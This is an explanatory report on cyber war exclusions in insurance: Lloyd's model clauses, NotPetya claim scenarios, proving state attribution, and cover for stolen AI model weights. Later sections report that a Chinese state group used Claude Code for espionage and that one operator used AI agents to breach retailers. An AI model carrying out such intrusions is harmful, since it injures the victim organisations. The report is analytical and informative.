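In January 2023 the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) revised the four model exclusions it had published in 2021, numbered LMA5564 to LMA5567. The revised versions' numbers end in A if they include wording on attribution and in B if they do not. Clifford Chance considered the B versions non-compliant, but according to the LMA's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), a list of wordings the LMA has assessed, an insurer can use a B version if it explains to Lloyd's how it will deal with attribution.

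Four definitions largely determine whether the exclusion applies. These come from LMA5567A, or LMA's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), whose text dates from the January 2023 revision:

- War is armed conflict involving physical force. One state may be fighting another, or the force may be part of a civil war, rebellion, revolution, insurrection, military action or usurpation of power.
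- A cyber operation is the use of a computer system by a state, or under its direction or control, to disrupt, degrade or deny access to a computer system, or to copy, remove, manipulate or destroy information in one.
- An impacted state is one where a cyber operation has had a "major detrimental impact". The impact must be on the state's security or defence, or on its functioning because of disruption to an essential service.
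- An essential service is one that a state needs to maintain its vital functions, such as banking, health care or utilities.

Under these definitions, a cyberattack alone cannot be a war, because war requires physical force. Espionage can count as a cyber operation, because copying information is enough to meet the definition. "Major detrimental impact" is the LMA's version of significant impairment.

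All four clauses exclude war. LMA5564 also excludes every cyber operation, however small its effects (LMA's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2025)). The other three exclude a cyber operation only if it is part of a war or the immediate preparation for one, or if it makes a state an impacted state.

LMA5565 covers other cyber operations up to special limits written into the policy, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains in *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*. LMA5566 has no special limits, so the policy's ordinary limit applies (LMA's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* (2025)). LMA5567 adds a write-back, which restores some of the cover that an exclusion removes. The write-back covers computers outside the impacted state, whether they belong to the customer or its service providers, unless the cyber operation is part of a war.

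The first version of LMA5567 excluded retaliatory cyber operations between any of seven "specified states" (China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the UK and the US) if at least two of them became impacted states (LMA's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025)). The 2023 revision dropped that exclusion. The first version's definition of a cyber operation also left out copying, so an insurer would have struggled to apply it to a spy who took files and damaged nothing.

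The wording also changed from "in the course of war" to "as part of a war", which favours customers. An insurer could argue that any attack during a war happened in its course, but an attack needs a closer connection to the fighting to be part of it. Adding "immediate preparation for a war" favours insurers, since the exclusion could then apply to an attack just before an invasion.

Insurers and brokers have written many variations, and the LMA's list has about 30 entries. In several wordings from AIG and one from Zurich, the exclusion for impacted states does not apply if an attack affects only the customer. This could matter a great deal to a national electricity company, because its failure alone might impair a state.

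### Seven types of clause

Lloyd's needed to keep track of these wordings, and a system for sorting them into seven types emerged in June 2023, according to Hopkins (2024), in *LMA publishes model state-backed cyber war exclusion clauses for cyber treaty reinsurance*. In May 2024 Rachel Turk, Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, updated the rules for each type in Market Bulletin Y5433 (Turk (2024), in *State backed cyber attack wordings*).

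| Type | What the wording excludes | Does Lloyd's allow it for insurance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All state-backed attacks, in war or peace | Yes |
| 2 | State-backed attacks that are part of a war, and all losses from other state-backed attacks that cause significant impairment | Yes |
| 3 | The same as Type 2, except that it covers losses outside the impaired state if the attack is not part of a war | Yes |
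| 4 | The same as Type 3, except that it also covers losses outside the warring states from attacks that are part of a war | Not for policies starting from 1 January 2025 |
| 5 | Similar losses to Type 2 or 3, but with a state's use of force in response and broad damage to infrastructure as the tests in place of significant impairment | Yes |
| 6 | Varies, because these are non-compliant wordings that Lloyd's permitted temporarily | Only until the permission expires |
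| 7 | Too little to comply, or nothing because the policy has no such clause | Not for policies starting from 1 July 2024 |

The common summary of the rule describes Type 1. Only one entry in the LMA's list, LMA5564, is Type 1, while about two-thirds are Type 3. The list does not show how many policies use each wording, so Type 1 could be more common in policies than in the list. But the range of permitted wordings confirms that Lloyd's does not require insurers to exclude every attack by a state.

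Type 5 relies on events that are easier to observe than the impairment of a state. AXA XL, for example, has one exclusion for cyber war and another for infrastructure failures. The broker Marsh has a similar pair of exclusions, but its infrastructure exclusion does not apply when the customer controls the infrastructure that fails.

Type 4 appealed to multinational companies because it covered them when a cyberattack in someone else's war spread to their computers. Turk wrote that this cover was outside Lloyd's standard risk appetite. Syndicates can still sell it, but they must grant it explicitly, for example in a separate product like the war policy Canopius launched in 2026. In July 2026 a syndicate run by Antares backed another such policy for American power, water and gas companies, capping both the total payout and the payout to each customer. Recamara (2026), in *Antares backs new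 affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators*, reports that Lloyd's approved the wording.

These rules still appear to be current. The web page LMA's *Cyber war clauses* refers to Y5381 and Y5433 and to no later bulletin.

### NotPetya under the new wordings

Suppose NotPetya destroyed an American company's computers in the United States, and the company claimed on a standalone cyber policy with one of the new exclusions. If the insurer could prove Russia was responsible, and the attack did not significantly impair the United States, coverage would depend on the attack's connection to a war and its effect on Ukraine.

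| Type | NotPetya was part of a war | It was not part of a war, but significantly impaired Ukraine | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 2 | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| 3 | Excluded | Covered | Covered |
| 4 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 5 | Excluded | Depends on the wording | Probably covered |

Under Type 3, which most of the listed wordings follow, the company could recover its losses only if NotPetya was not part of a war. The insurer would point to the armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine and to the American charges against Russian military intelligence officers.

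The company would reply that an attack by one side in a conflict is not automatically part of that conflict. The insurer would have to show that malware hidden in accounting software was connected to the fighting, and LMA5567A does not define "part of a war". The company's case would be much weaker if Russia had launched NotPetya in March 2022, during its full-scale invasion.

The new wordings therefore avoid only some of the dispute in Merck's case. Lawyers would no longer need to argue about whether a cyberattack can be "hostile or warlike", because the exclusions name cyber operations. But they could still argue about how closely an attack must be connected to a war. The answer may also depend on which country's court decides, since Simmons & Simmons think an English court might well have decided Merck's case differently.

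If NotPetya was not part of a war, most of the claim could depend on where the damaged computers were. Suppose the company lost $100 million, including $5 million from computers at its Kyiv office, and the attack significantly impaired Ukraine. Types 1 and 2 would exclude the whole loss. Types 3 and 4 would exclude only the $5 million, leaving $95 million subject to the policy's deductible and limit.

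The write-back in LMA5567A includes indirect effects, so it would still apply to the American computers even if the malware had reached them through a server in Ukraine, as it did at Merck. It would not apply to losses from the failure of an outside provider's servers in Ukraine, even if the company that relied on them had no office there.

The law firm Carey Olsen considers a proposal by an author named Bateman to base the exclusion on geography instead of attribution. For NotPetya, only losses inside Ukraine would then be excluded, the same result as under Types 3 and 4 if the attack was not part of a war. Insurers would no longer have to prove who was responsible, but Carey Olsen doubts they would want this result, because they would have to pay for the collateral damage outside Ukraine.

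### Why Lloyd's worries about attacks by states

Lloyd's introduced the rule because of accumulation risk. It warned in Y5381 that state-backed attacks can happen without a physical war and that their ability to spread "creates a similar systemic risk to insurers" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2022).

This worries insurers more than the average cost of claims would suggest. Suppose, for example, that an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of making a $1 million claim in a given year. It can expect about 100 claims, costing $100 million in total. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about 10 claims, so the insurer will rarely see more than 130.

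If there is also a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that hits 2,000 customers together, the average number of claims rises by only 20 a year, which adds $20 million to the expected cost. But when the attack comes, the insurer owes $2 billion at once. An extra $20 million a year in premiums would take a century to raise that much, so the insurer needs capital or reinsurance from the start.

The *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), submitted to the US Treasury by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, explains that insurers cannot easily spread this risk because companies everywhere use the same few operating systems and cloud providers. Insurers must therefore hold more capital for every dollar of cover, which raises prices and limits how much they can sell. Reinsurers face the same difficulty because the insurers they cover all have customers who rely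 on the same technology.

Turk argues for treating state-backed attacks separately because a state may want to disrupt another state, and may therefore design its attack to cause failures across a whole economy. Critics can object that criminals and accidents can cause equally widespread losses. Turk accepts much of this objection, writing that systemic risk does not come only from state-backed attacks and that not all of them pose a systemic risk.

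Criminals differ from state attackers in that they generally want their victims to recover and pay, but a widespread failure can happen without anyone intending it. The *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), from the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, models three events that could hit many insured companies and would not require a state attacker: a ransomware attack on an email provider, a ransomware attack on an operating system, and the mass revocation of certificates from a leading certificate authority. These certificates vouch for the identity of websites and software, so many secure connections could fail if they suddenly became invalid.

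The significant impairment test is also a poor measure of accumulation, because it depends on the harm to a state, while an insurer's total loss depends on how many of its customers an attack hits. Suppose a state hides destructive code in software used by 5,000 small companies in 30 countries. If no country's essential services suffer and the attack is not part of a war, Types 2 and 3 would not exclude the losses, even though thousands of customers might claim at once. An attack that shut down a small country's hospitals could meet the test even if the insurer had only one customer there.

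Insurers could more directly limit their losses from many claims at once by capping payouts for any widespread event. Chubb and CyberAcuView, the insurers' data organisation, have wordings that treat widespread events separately, and the LMA encourages managing agents to monitor and manage the limits they offer under these wordings. Insurers could apply such a cap without proving who caused the event, but it would also reduce cover for criminal attacks, which most customers buy cyber insurance to protect against.

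The exclusion for state-backed attacks therefore helps to limit insurers' total exposure, but it does not measure any customer's security, because none of the five requirements or seven types depends on a customer's defences. Y5433 does include an assessment of syndicates. During part of 2024, only syndicates that Lloyd's had rated "Advanced" could renew policies with Type 4 clauses. A Type 1 exclusion in an AI developer's policy would not show that the insurer considered the developer's defences weak, because the insurer might use the same exclusion for a chain of bakeries.

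The choice of wording affects how much an insurer could lose to state attacks. With a Type 1 exclusion, it pays for such an attack only if it cannot prove that a state was responsible. With Type 2 or 3, it may have to pay for many peacetime attacks that harm a single company, which gives it more incentive to find out whether the customer could resist them. Anyone relying on the common summary of the rule would wrongly conclude that no insurer at Lloyd's has this incentive.

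### How the rest of the market responded

Lloyd's cannot impose its rule on insurers elsewhere, but Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported it, according to Clifford Chance. Munich Re also published an exclusion close to LMA5567A (Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023)). Its version does not mention preparation for a war, so it may be slightly more generous to a company hit just before an invasion. Other international insurers, including Zurich and AXA XL, have wordings on the LMA's list.

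In March 2026 Simmons & Simmons reported that cyber war exclusions outside Lloyd's were often identical or similar to NMA464, a war exclusion that insurers have used since before the Second World War. That wording was not written for cyberattacks, so it could lead to more disputes like Merck's.

A company that buys its cover in layers can have gaps if its insurers' exclusions differ. According to *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022), by the Australian law firm Allens, Lloyd's insurers are highly likely to take part in the upper layers of large programmes. Suppose an insurer with an old war exclusion covers the first $10 million of a loss, and a Lloyd's syndicate using LMA5566 covers the next $10 million. A state then attacks a country's banks in peacetime, and the company loses $20 million. The first insurer might have to pay if a court followed the reasoning in Merck's case, but the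 syndicate could refuse.

The rule also affects insurers outside Lloyd's through reinsurance. Insurers pass around half of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, according to the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank. Under Y5433, Lloyd's syndicates that sell cyber reinsurance must meet the same requirements as those that sell insurance, with slightly later deadlines. Hopkins explains that some of the LMA's model reinsurance clauses let a syndicate accept the original insurer's exclusion if that exclusion meets the requirements for Type 3. An insurer with a weaker exclusion may therefore cover some attacks that a syndicate will not reinsure.

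Insurers were slow to adopt the first model clauses. Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* (2022) described continuing concerns about the wording and other practical matters, even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had increased fears of cyber war. The bulletin forced syndicates to act, but some thought it put them at a disadvantage against competitors with no such rule, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024).

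Lawyers' main complaint was that the clauses were vague. Lloyd's had promised that robust wordings would reduce disputes, but some observers told the press in 2022 that they expected more disputes, because it is hard to determine whether a state was behind an attack. Clifford Chance called the phrase "major detrimental impact" unclear and questioned whether the model clauses met the bulletin's own requirement to define key terms. It also objected that the clauses exclude losses caused indirectly. In the 2023 version of LMA5567, the words "directly or indirectly" apply to war but not to cyber operations, so this objection is strongest for losses from war.

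Brokers responded by drafting alternatives for their customers. Marsh's first wording on the LMA's list is a Type 4 clause, which covered companies outside the warring states. Its exclusion for impacted states did not apply to an attack that affected only the customer or only one provider of essential services. Lloyd's no longer allows Type 4 clauses, but Marsh and another broker, WTW, now have Type 5 wordings. Aon has two Type 3 wordings. A large company with a good broker may therefore get better terms than a small one with the same defences.

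FDD reports that some customers, facing higher costs and narrower cover, have decided to do without cyber insurance or pay for losses themselves. It wants war exclusions to apply only where there are major combat operations within a clear geographic boundary, so that a cyberattack would normally remain covered even if a state had some involvement. Insurers have paid claims for attacks attributed to states, but FDD sees signs that they are becoming less willing to.

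### Should governments share the risk?

Even with these exclusions, insurers could face losses they cannot afford. In September 2026 the reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics concluded that extreme cyber accumulation and similar risks "by definition exceed the private-sector risk-bearing capacity" (reported by Hinton, 2026, in *Swiss Re*). They want governments, insurers and investors to share such risks, for example by selling insurance-linked securities, whose buyers can lose money if a specified disaster happens.

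Their study used a large language model to classify the risks that 91 large American companies disclosed to investors. In 2026, 98 percent of the companies named cyberattacks, up from 91 percent in 2019. This confirms that companies worry about cyberattacks but does not measure how much insurers could pay. The report's figures on concentration are more relevant. Three firms controlled 70 percent of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, so one failure could affect many insured companies. Swiss Re would benefit if governments took on the most extreme losses, although that does not make its assessment wrong.

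The United States already has a government backstop for terrorism insurance, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP). It pays only if the Treasury certifies an event as an act of terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first covers a deductible equal to 20 percent of its relevant premiums from the previous year. The government then pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that, subject to a yearly cap of $100 billion on the whole programme.

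For example, an insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums might owe its customers $700 million after a certified attack. It would pay the first $200 million and 20 percent of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million.

TRIP is unlikely to help with most attacks by states, because an event must be violent or coercive to qualify. Recamara notes that a state-backed attack on a pipeline could cause catastrophic economic disruption without meeting that standard. According to FDD, the Treasury has never certified an event under the programme. In June 2022 the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, recommended that the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security assess coverage for cyber losses. It still listed both recommendations as open in a later statement to Congress.

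The programme expires at the end of 2027. In March 2026 the Treasury asked in a Federal Register notice for comments on renewal and on cyber losses. The House passed a bill in June to extend the programme through 2034 (Hemenway (2026), in *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). A committee later voted unanimously for renewal, but Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supported it, described cyber as unfinished business (Recamara (2026), in *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*).

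FDD proposes a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses. It would start paying when industry-wide losses passed a threshold, so nobody would have to certify an attack as terrorism. Insurers would pay a fixed amount first and a share of anything above it. The government would pay the rest up to a cap, then recover its money through a surcharge on later policies.

The programme would not cover losses that insurers exclude as war. FDD argues that insurers consider these losses impossible to model, and that requiring insurers to offer cover for them would change the programme's purpose. If the government wanted to protect companies from cyber war, it could sell them insurance itself or compensate them after an attack. So even if Congress adopted the proposal, many of the attacks that Lloyd's requires insurers to exclude would remain uninsured.

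The proposal would require insurers that join to share anonymised data on cyber incidents, which could help them judge companies' security. FDD notes that researchers can rarely compare an incident with the safeguards the victim had in place. Better data on both could show which safeguards work against criminals and, to some extent, against states.

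## How would an insurer show that a state was behind an attack?

A cyber policy will usually cover the loss if criminals send malware that wipes 5,000 computers. If a government sent the same malware, a Type 1 exclusion would remove the cover entirely, and most other types would remove at least some of it if the attack was part of a war or significantly impaired a state. The insurer and policyholder therefore cannot know what the insurer owes until someone works out who was responsible.

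An insurer that relies on an exclusion must prove that it applies, according to Allens, including that the war or the state's actions caused the loss. Lockton's *Cyber insurance* says that under typical wording the insurer must prove both that a state carried out or directed the attack and that the attack was part of a war or had a major detrimental impact on a state. If a country at war directs cyberattacks at a weapons maker and a soft drinks maker in the enemy country, Lockton expects the exclusion to apply to the weapons maker but probably not to the drinks maker, whose connection to the war is harder to see.

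If nobody can establish who attacked, the exclusion fails and the insurer has to pay an otherwise valid claim.

### Attribution terms in the model clauses

Kennedys reproduces in full the steps in the first LMA clauses, from November 2021. The "primary but not exclusive factor" was whether the government of the country containing the affected computer blamed another state. While both sides waited for that government, the insurer could rely on its own reasonable inference, and the clauses provided that "no loss shall be paid". If the government took unreasonably long (a period the clauses did not define), stayed silent or declared itself unable to name a state, the insurer had to prove its case with other evidence.

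The 2023 revision dropped this sequence. In LMA5567A, the insurer and customer consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available to them, which "may include" a formal attribution by the government of the country where the computer is located (LMA). A government's statement no longer has priority, and the insurer has lost its express right to withhold payment while it waits for one. The insurer still bears the burden of proof. Clifford Chance still expects attribution to cause more disputes than any other part of the clauses.

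Munich Re's 2023 wording also sets an order for establishing attribution, but it relies on a different government, that of the "impacted state". An attack that was part of a war might not impair any state badly enough for it to count as "impacted", leaving no government to consult. The wording lets the insurer rely on a "reasonable inference" if the impacted state has not attributed the attack, but requires the insurer to prove attribution if that state "does not" attribute it. A court might have to decide at what point a government's silence means the insurer can no longer rely on inference and must have proof.

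The B versions of the LMA clauses have no terms for attributing an attack to a state. LMA5564B, for example, goes straight from the exclusion to the definitions (LMA). Thirteen wordings on the LMA list lack attribution terms, including some from Beazley, AIG and Zurich. Lloyd's requires an explanation in place of these terms, but it is not part of the clause the customer agrees to. The insurer would still have to prove that the exclusion applied, without any agreed standard for the evidence.

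A large company may have several of these arrangements at once. The broker Marsh has found customers with five or more different war exclusions in the same stack of policies, as Rosanes reports in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*. One insurer might accept a claim while the insurer above it waits for a government to say who was behind the attack.

### How long NotPetya's victims would have waited

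Governments blamed Russia for NotPetya unusually clearly, but most of them took months to do so.

| Date | Event | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 0 |
| 1 July 2017 | Ukraine's security service blames Russia | 4 |
| 12 January 2018 | The Washington Post reports that the CIA has blamed Russia's military | 199 |
| 15 February 2018 | The British and American governments publicly blame Russia's military | 233 |
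| 16 February 2018 | Australia publicly blames Russia | 234 |
| 15 October 2020 | An American grand jury charges six Russian officers | 1,206 |

Ukraine's security service said the same hackers had attacked the country's power grid in December 2016, and a Kremlin spokesman dismissed the accusation (Fortune's *Ukraine Blames Russian Security Services for Recent Cyber Attack* (2017)). The service drew partly on data from antivirus companies, according to RFE/RL's *Ukraine Security Service Blames Russia For Recent Cyberattack*.

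The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* included the National Cyber Security Centre's assessment that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible". The White House also attributed the attack to the Russian military within hours (Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018)), and the Australian Government's *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia* followed the next day.

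Suppose an American company with a branch in Kyiv had held a policy with the 2021 wording. For its Kyiv computers, the relevant government was Ukraine's, which blamed Russia after four days. For its American computers, the company could have waited 233 days for a statement from the American government, with no payment in the meantime. If it had borrowed $95 million at 8 percent for those 233 days, the interest would have been about $4.9 million. The company could have argued that the delay had become unreasonable, but the insurer could then have tried to prove Russia's responsibility in other ways.

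If the company had also had a branch in Moscow, the relevant government for the computers there would have been Russia's. NotPetya hit Russian businesses too, and Russia's embassy in London called the British accusation "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). If Ukraine counted as an impacted state, Munich Re's wording would have avoided this problem by giving weight to Ukraine's view wherever the computers were. But Ukraine was already in conflict with Russia and had its own reasons to blame Russia quickly.

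Under the 2023 wording, an insurer would not have to wait for a government to attribute the attack, but Lockton warns that gathering evidence may still delay payment. The customer needs lawyers, investigators and recovery specialists immediately, perhaps weeks before anyone identifies the attacker, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Lloyd's of London to exclude state-backed cyber attacks from coverage* (2022). Simmons & Simmons suggest that insurers may pay these early costs but reserve the right to deny cover later.

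### Who gains from blaming a state?

If an insurer can show that a state was responsible for an attack, it can save money on a large claim and the customer can lose its cover. Each side therefore has reason to hire experts who favour its own answer. PropertyCasualty360 predicts a "battle of the experts" if an insurer makes the attribution itself. Merck's case came close to this, but the courts ruled without deciding who was behind the attack.

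A customer may also want the public to believe that only a very capable attacker could have broken in, but want its insurer to believe that ordinary criminals did it. After a breach at the Australian telephone company Optus in 2022, its chief executive suggested that the attack had been sophisticated. The government's cyber security minister rejected that description, according to the law firm Mallesons' commentary *Lloyd’s of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions*. An insurer could use such statements against a customer, although a statement made to excuse a breach would be poor evidence of who the attacker was.

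Governments have the best intelligence but often keep it to themselves. Mallesons explains that naming a state can reveal sources and methods, or damage diplomatic and trade relations. By 2022 Australia had publicly blamed another state for malicious cyber activity only eight times. In 2020 its prime minister announced that a "sophisticated state-based cyber actor" was targeting Australian organisations, but did not name the state.

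More recently, attackers interfered with water systems in at least seven American states, including more than 30 community systems in Minnesota. Federal authorities were investigating whether Iranian hackers were responsible, but nobody had definitively identified the attackers when Snape (2026) wrote *Water utility attacks revive cyber insurance's war exclusion debate*.

When a government does publicly blame a state for an attack, its diplomatic language could affect private claims worth hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Kennedys, the White House called NotPetya part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine and linked it to the continuing conflict there. An insurer with a modern exclusion would quote that statement to show that Russia was responsible and that the attack was part of a war. The customer could object that a press statement is a political document and that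 nobody can cross-examine the intelligence agencies behind it.

### Hackers with two employers

Even an insurer that correctly identifies the hackers may not be able to tell whether they were working for a state. In August 2026, American prosecutors announced expanded charges against members of the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company. It is accused of breaking into 144 American universities and at least 42 private companies in a campaign that lasted until at least December 2017. Rosanes reports that many of the intrusions were for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but that two websites inside Iran also sold stolen academic data. An insurer could therefore prove that Mabna broke into a particular company without knowing who ordered the break-in.

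The 2021 clauses applied to operations "by or on behalf of" a state. Mallesons wondered whether that included criminals whom a government merely tolerates because their crimes suit its foreign policy. The 2023 clauses apply only to operations that a state carries out, directs or controls, which makes the insurer's task harder. Simmons & Simmons observe that it may be easier to show that a state backs a group than that it backed a specific attack. They give the example of Handala, a group that loudly declares its allegiance to a state. But the 2023 definition concerns the operation, so an insurer would need more than evidence about the group.

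Suppose investigators are 80 percent sure that a particular group carried out an attack, and that the group does 60 percent of its work for a state. If no other suspect had state backing, the chance that this was a state operation would be 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent. A party in a civil case generally has to show that its account is more likely than not, so the insurer would narrowly fail without evidence about this particular attack, such as the choice of target or what the hackers did with the files.

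### Anthropic names a Chinese state group

Private companies also identify attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) blamed the campaign on a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including banks, technology companies and government agencies (Intelligize's *Use of Anthropic’s Tools in Cyberattack Sounds Alarm for AI Risk*).

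Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its conclusion but did not name the targets or explain how it identified the hackers, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry objected to "accusations made without evidence".

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont also criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, CyberScoop reported. Reports on intrusions usually include these details, such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of the computers they used, so that other victims can recognise the same campaign. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains why they matter. The indicators would have helped to link the intrusions to one another, but would not necessarily have shown that a government ordered them.

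If one of the 30 targets had claimed on a policy with a Type 1 exclusion, the whole claim could have depended on this attribution. Anthropic ran the model the hackers used, so it probably had evidence that neither the customer nor the insurer could have collected. But Anthropic's conclusion alone, however confident, would be a weak basis for refusing to pay. The insurer would need Anthropic's records, and Anthropic would have no duty under the policy to supply them.

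### Do AI agents make attackers harder to tell apart?

Attackers disguised themselves long before they had AI. They routed attacks through several countries, copied fragments of other groups' code and worked during another country's office hours. Jake Bernardes of Gambit Security, a company that sells recovery tools, thinks AI agents make such disguises much easier. He says an agent can study a known group's methods and reproduce them, so one person in Milwaukee can look like a Russian-sponsored team (Hinton (2026), in *AI Lets One Attacker Look Like A Nation-State*).

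Gambit's own research gives some support to this. A single operator with little apparent skill used AI agents to launch 105 attack projects against online retailers in six days and broke into at least 27 companies. The scans cost about $25 a company. Investigators could once have taken activity on that scale as a sign of a well-funded team.

AI could greatly weaken an insurer's case if that case rests on an attack's skill and scale. Suppose states are behind 15 percent of attacks, in line with Verizon's figure, and 80 percent of their attacks show great skill and scale, compared with 5 percent of other attacks. An attack with those features would then have a 74 percent chance of being a state's work. If AI raised the 5 percent to 40 percent, that chance would fall to 26 percent. Because the insurer has the burden of proof, the added uncertainty would generally help customers.

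AI doesn't completely hide who an attacker is, though Bernardes claims it does. Gambit could tell that the retail attacks it studied came from one Chinese-speaking operator, and the theft of payment card data pointed to an ordinary criminal motive. AI companies may also have records of what attackers did with their models, as Anthropic did, but they won't if the attacker downloaded the model and ran it on private computers.

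### No court test yet

No insurer appears to have enforced one of the new exclusions in court. In March 2026 Simmons & Simmons described the new cyber wordings as "largely untested", and Lockton wrote in its undated guide that it knew of no cyber policy claim denied because of a war exclusion. Both firms could have missed private arbitrations and confidential settlements.

Insurers may have had few suitable cases, because most state intrusions into companies are not part of a war and do not impair a country. Rosanes expects that policies with LMA5567 would generally cover intrusions like Mabna's. Insurers may also be avoiding an expensive dispute over evidence they cannot obtain. An insurer that pays a $5 million claim to avoid that dispute might still contest a $500 million claim.

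### Naming an attacker and stopping one

Investigators identify an attacker from traces such as code, servers, timing and choice of target, sometimes with the help of secret intelligence. An underwriter deciding whether to cover a company needs to know how its defences would perform against a future attack. A forensic report may help with both tasks, because it can also show how the intruder got in. But the underwriter can learn little about the quality of the defences from the intruder's identity. A state's hackers may enter through an unpatched server that an amateur could have found, so a company that loses files to a foreign government may have lacked even the basic safeguards of RAND's SL1.

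## What would insurance pay if a state stole an AI developer's model weights?

NotPetya was expensive for insurers because it stopped companies from operating, whereas a state stealing model weights would want the developer to keep operating normally and not notice the theft.

Suppose a foreign state's hackers spend four months inside the network of an American AI developer, copy the weights of its best model and leave. The developer's service never slows down. Three months later an intelligence agency warns the company, which hires investigators who confirm the theft. The company has a standalone cyber policy with a $5 million deductible and a $100 million limit. The developer would probably recover part of what it spent on investigators and lawyers, but nothing for the weights.

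AI developers do not publish their policies, but some standard wordings are public. Tokio Marine HCC's *cyberguard plus policy* (2026) is a sample with blanks for the customer's name and limits. Coalition (2026) is a real policy issued to the town council of Barton-upon-Humber in England, which paid £198.24 for a year's cover of up to £250,000. A leading AI developer would buy far more cover, and its broker would negotiate changes, so these wordings are only a guide to what its policy might contain.

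| Loss | Coalition | Tokio Marine HCC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators and lawyers | Covered, unless the intellectual property exclusion applies | Covered, unless the trade secret exclusion applies |
| Interrupted business | Nothing to claim, because nothing stopped | Nothing to claim, because nothing stopped |
| Value of the weights | Excluded | No clause pays for it |
| Customers lost because of bad publicity | Covered for a limited period, with the same doubt about intellectual property | Covered for a limited period, with the same doubt about trade secrets |
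| Other people's financial losses, if the developer is liable | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Other people's physical injuries | Excluded | Excluded |

### Investigators and lawyers

Both policies pay for the response to a break-in even if the intruder damages nothing. Coalition's definition of a security failure includes any unauthorised access to the customer's computers. Tokio Marine HCC pays for forensic experts to find the source and extent of a breach, and for lawyers to advise on whom the customer must notify. If the insurer consents, the policy also pays for a security assessment and staff training afterwards. An older American sample policy from Chubb (2019) also covers the cost of responding to an incident.

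The developer must discover the theft while it has a policy. Coalition's wording covers break-ins that happened before the policy began, provided no senior executive knew of them or could have foreseen a claim. The three-month delay would therefore not matter, even if the developer had renewed its policy in between. If nobody ever warned the developer, it could not make a claim.

The bigger obstacle to a payout is that weights are probably a trade secret. Tokio Marine HCC excludes any event "in any way involving" the theft or copying of a trade secret. It makes an exception for lawsuits against the customer for failing to prevent such a theft, but not for the customer's own costs. An insurer could therefore refuse to pay for the investigation but cover a later lawsuit.

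The developer could reply that its investigators were examining a break-in, and that nobody knew what the hackers had taken until the work was nearly finished. That is a reasonable argument for covering the early costs, but a weaker one for covering the costs after investigators confirmed the theft.

Coalition's intellectual property exclusion also mentions the misappropriation of trade secrets. Its exceptions concern claims that the customer violated someone else's rights, which suggests that the exclusion is aimed at such claims. But the wording does not clearly limit it to them, so an insurer could try to apply it to stolen weights too.

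In American and British law, information generally counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. In principle, then, only a developer that had guarded its weights badly could argue that they were not a trade secret and that the exclusion did not apply.

If the state bribed an employee instead of hacking in, the claim would depend partly on the employee's rank. Tokio Marine HCC's policy excludes dishonest acts by employees, but the exclusion doesn't apply to any insured who took no part in the acts and didn't know about them, so the company would probably keep its cover. Coalition's policy excludes dishonest acts only by senior executives, including the chief information security officer, so the company could lose its cover if that officer sold the weights.

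### The value of the weights

Coalition's policy pays to restore digital files after a theft, but a developer whose weights were stolen would still have its own copy and so have nothing to restore. The policy also excludes "the economic or market value of any digital assets, including trade secrets" and the cost of redoing the work in those files, so the developer could not claim for training a new model to regain its lead.

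Tokio Marine HCC reaches the same result through different terms. It pays for data recovery only if a system has failed or degraded, and it excludes the market value of data from business interruption claims. According to Beazley's guide to its American wording, its data recovery cover also excludes the value of data that is not restored.

Insurers have good reasons to avoid covering this loss. The developer would still have the weights after the theft, so they would not lose all their value. If a model would have brought in $20 billion in sales before a better one replaced it, and a company using the stolen copy took 5 percent of those sales, the developer would lose $1 billion in sales. If the state used the copy only for espionage, the developer might lose no sales. The developer would know much more than the insurer about which outcome was likely, and would gain from claiming the larger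 loss.

Some specialist insurers cover intellectual property. Many of their policies pay legal costs, either for suing someone who infringes the customer's rights or for defending the customer against an infringement claim. Cover for legal costs alone would be of little use here, because a lawsuit against a foreign state would rarely recover much. A few policies cover the lost value of a stolen trade secret. To sell that cover for model weights, an insurer would need to agree on a value or a valuation method with the developer beforehand, and would want to see how the developer protected the file. Unlike an ordinary cyber insurer, it would then have a financial reason to examine how the weights were stored.

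### Shutting down by choice

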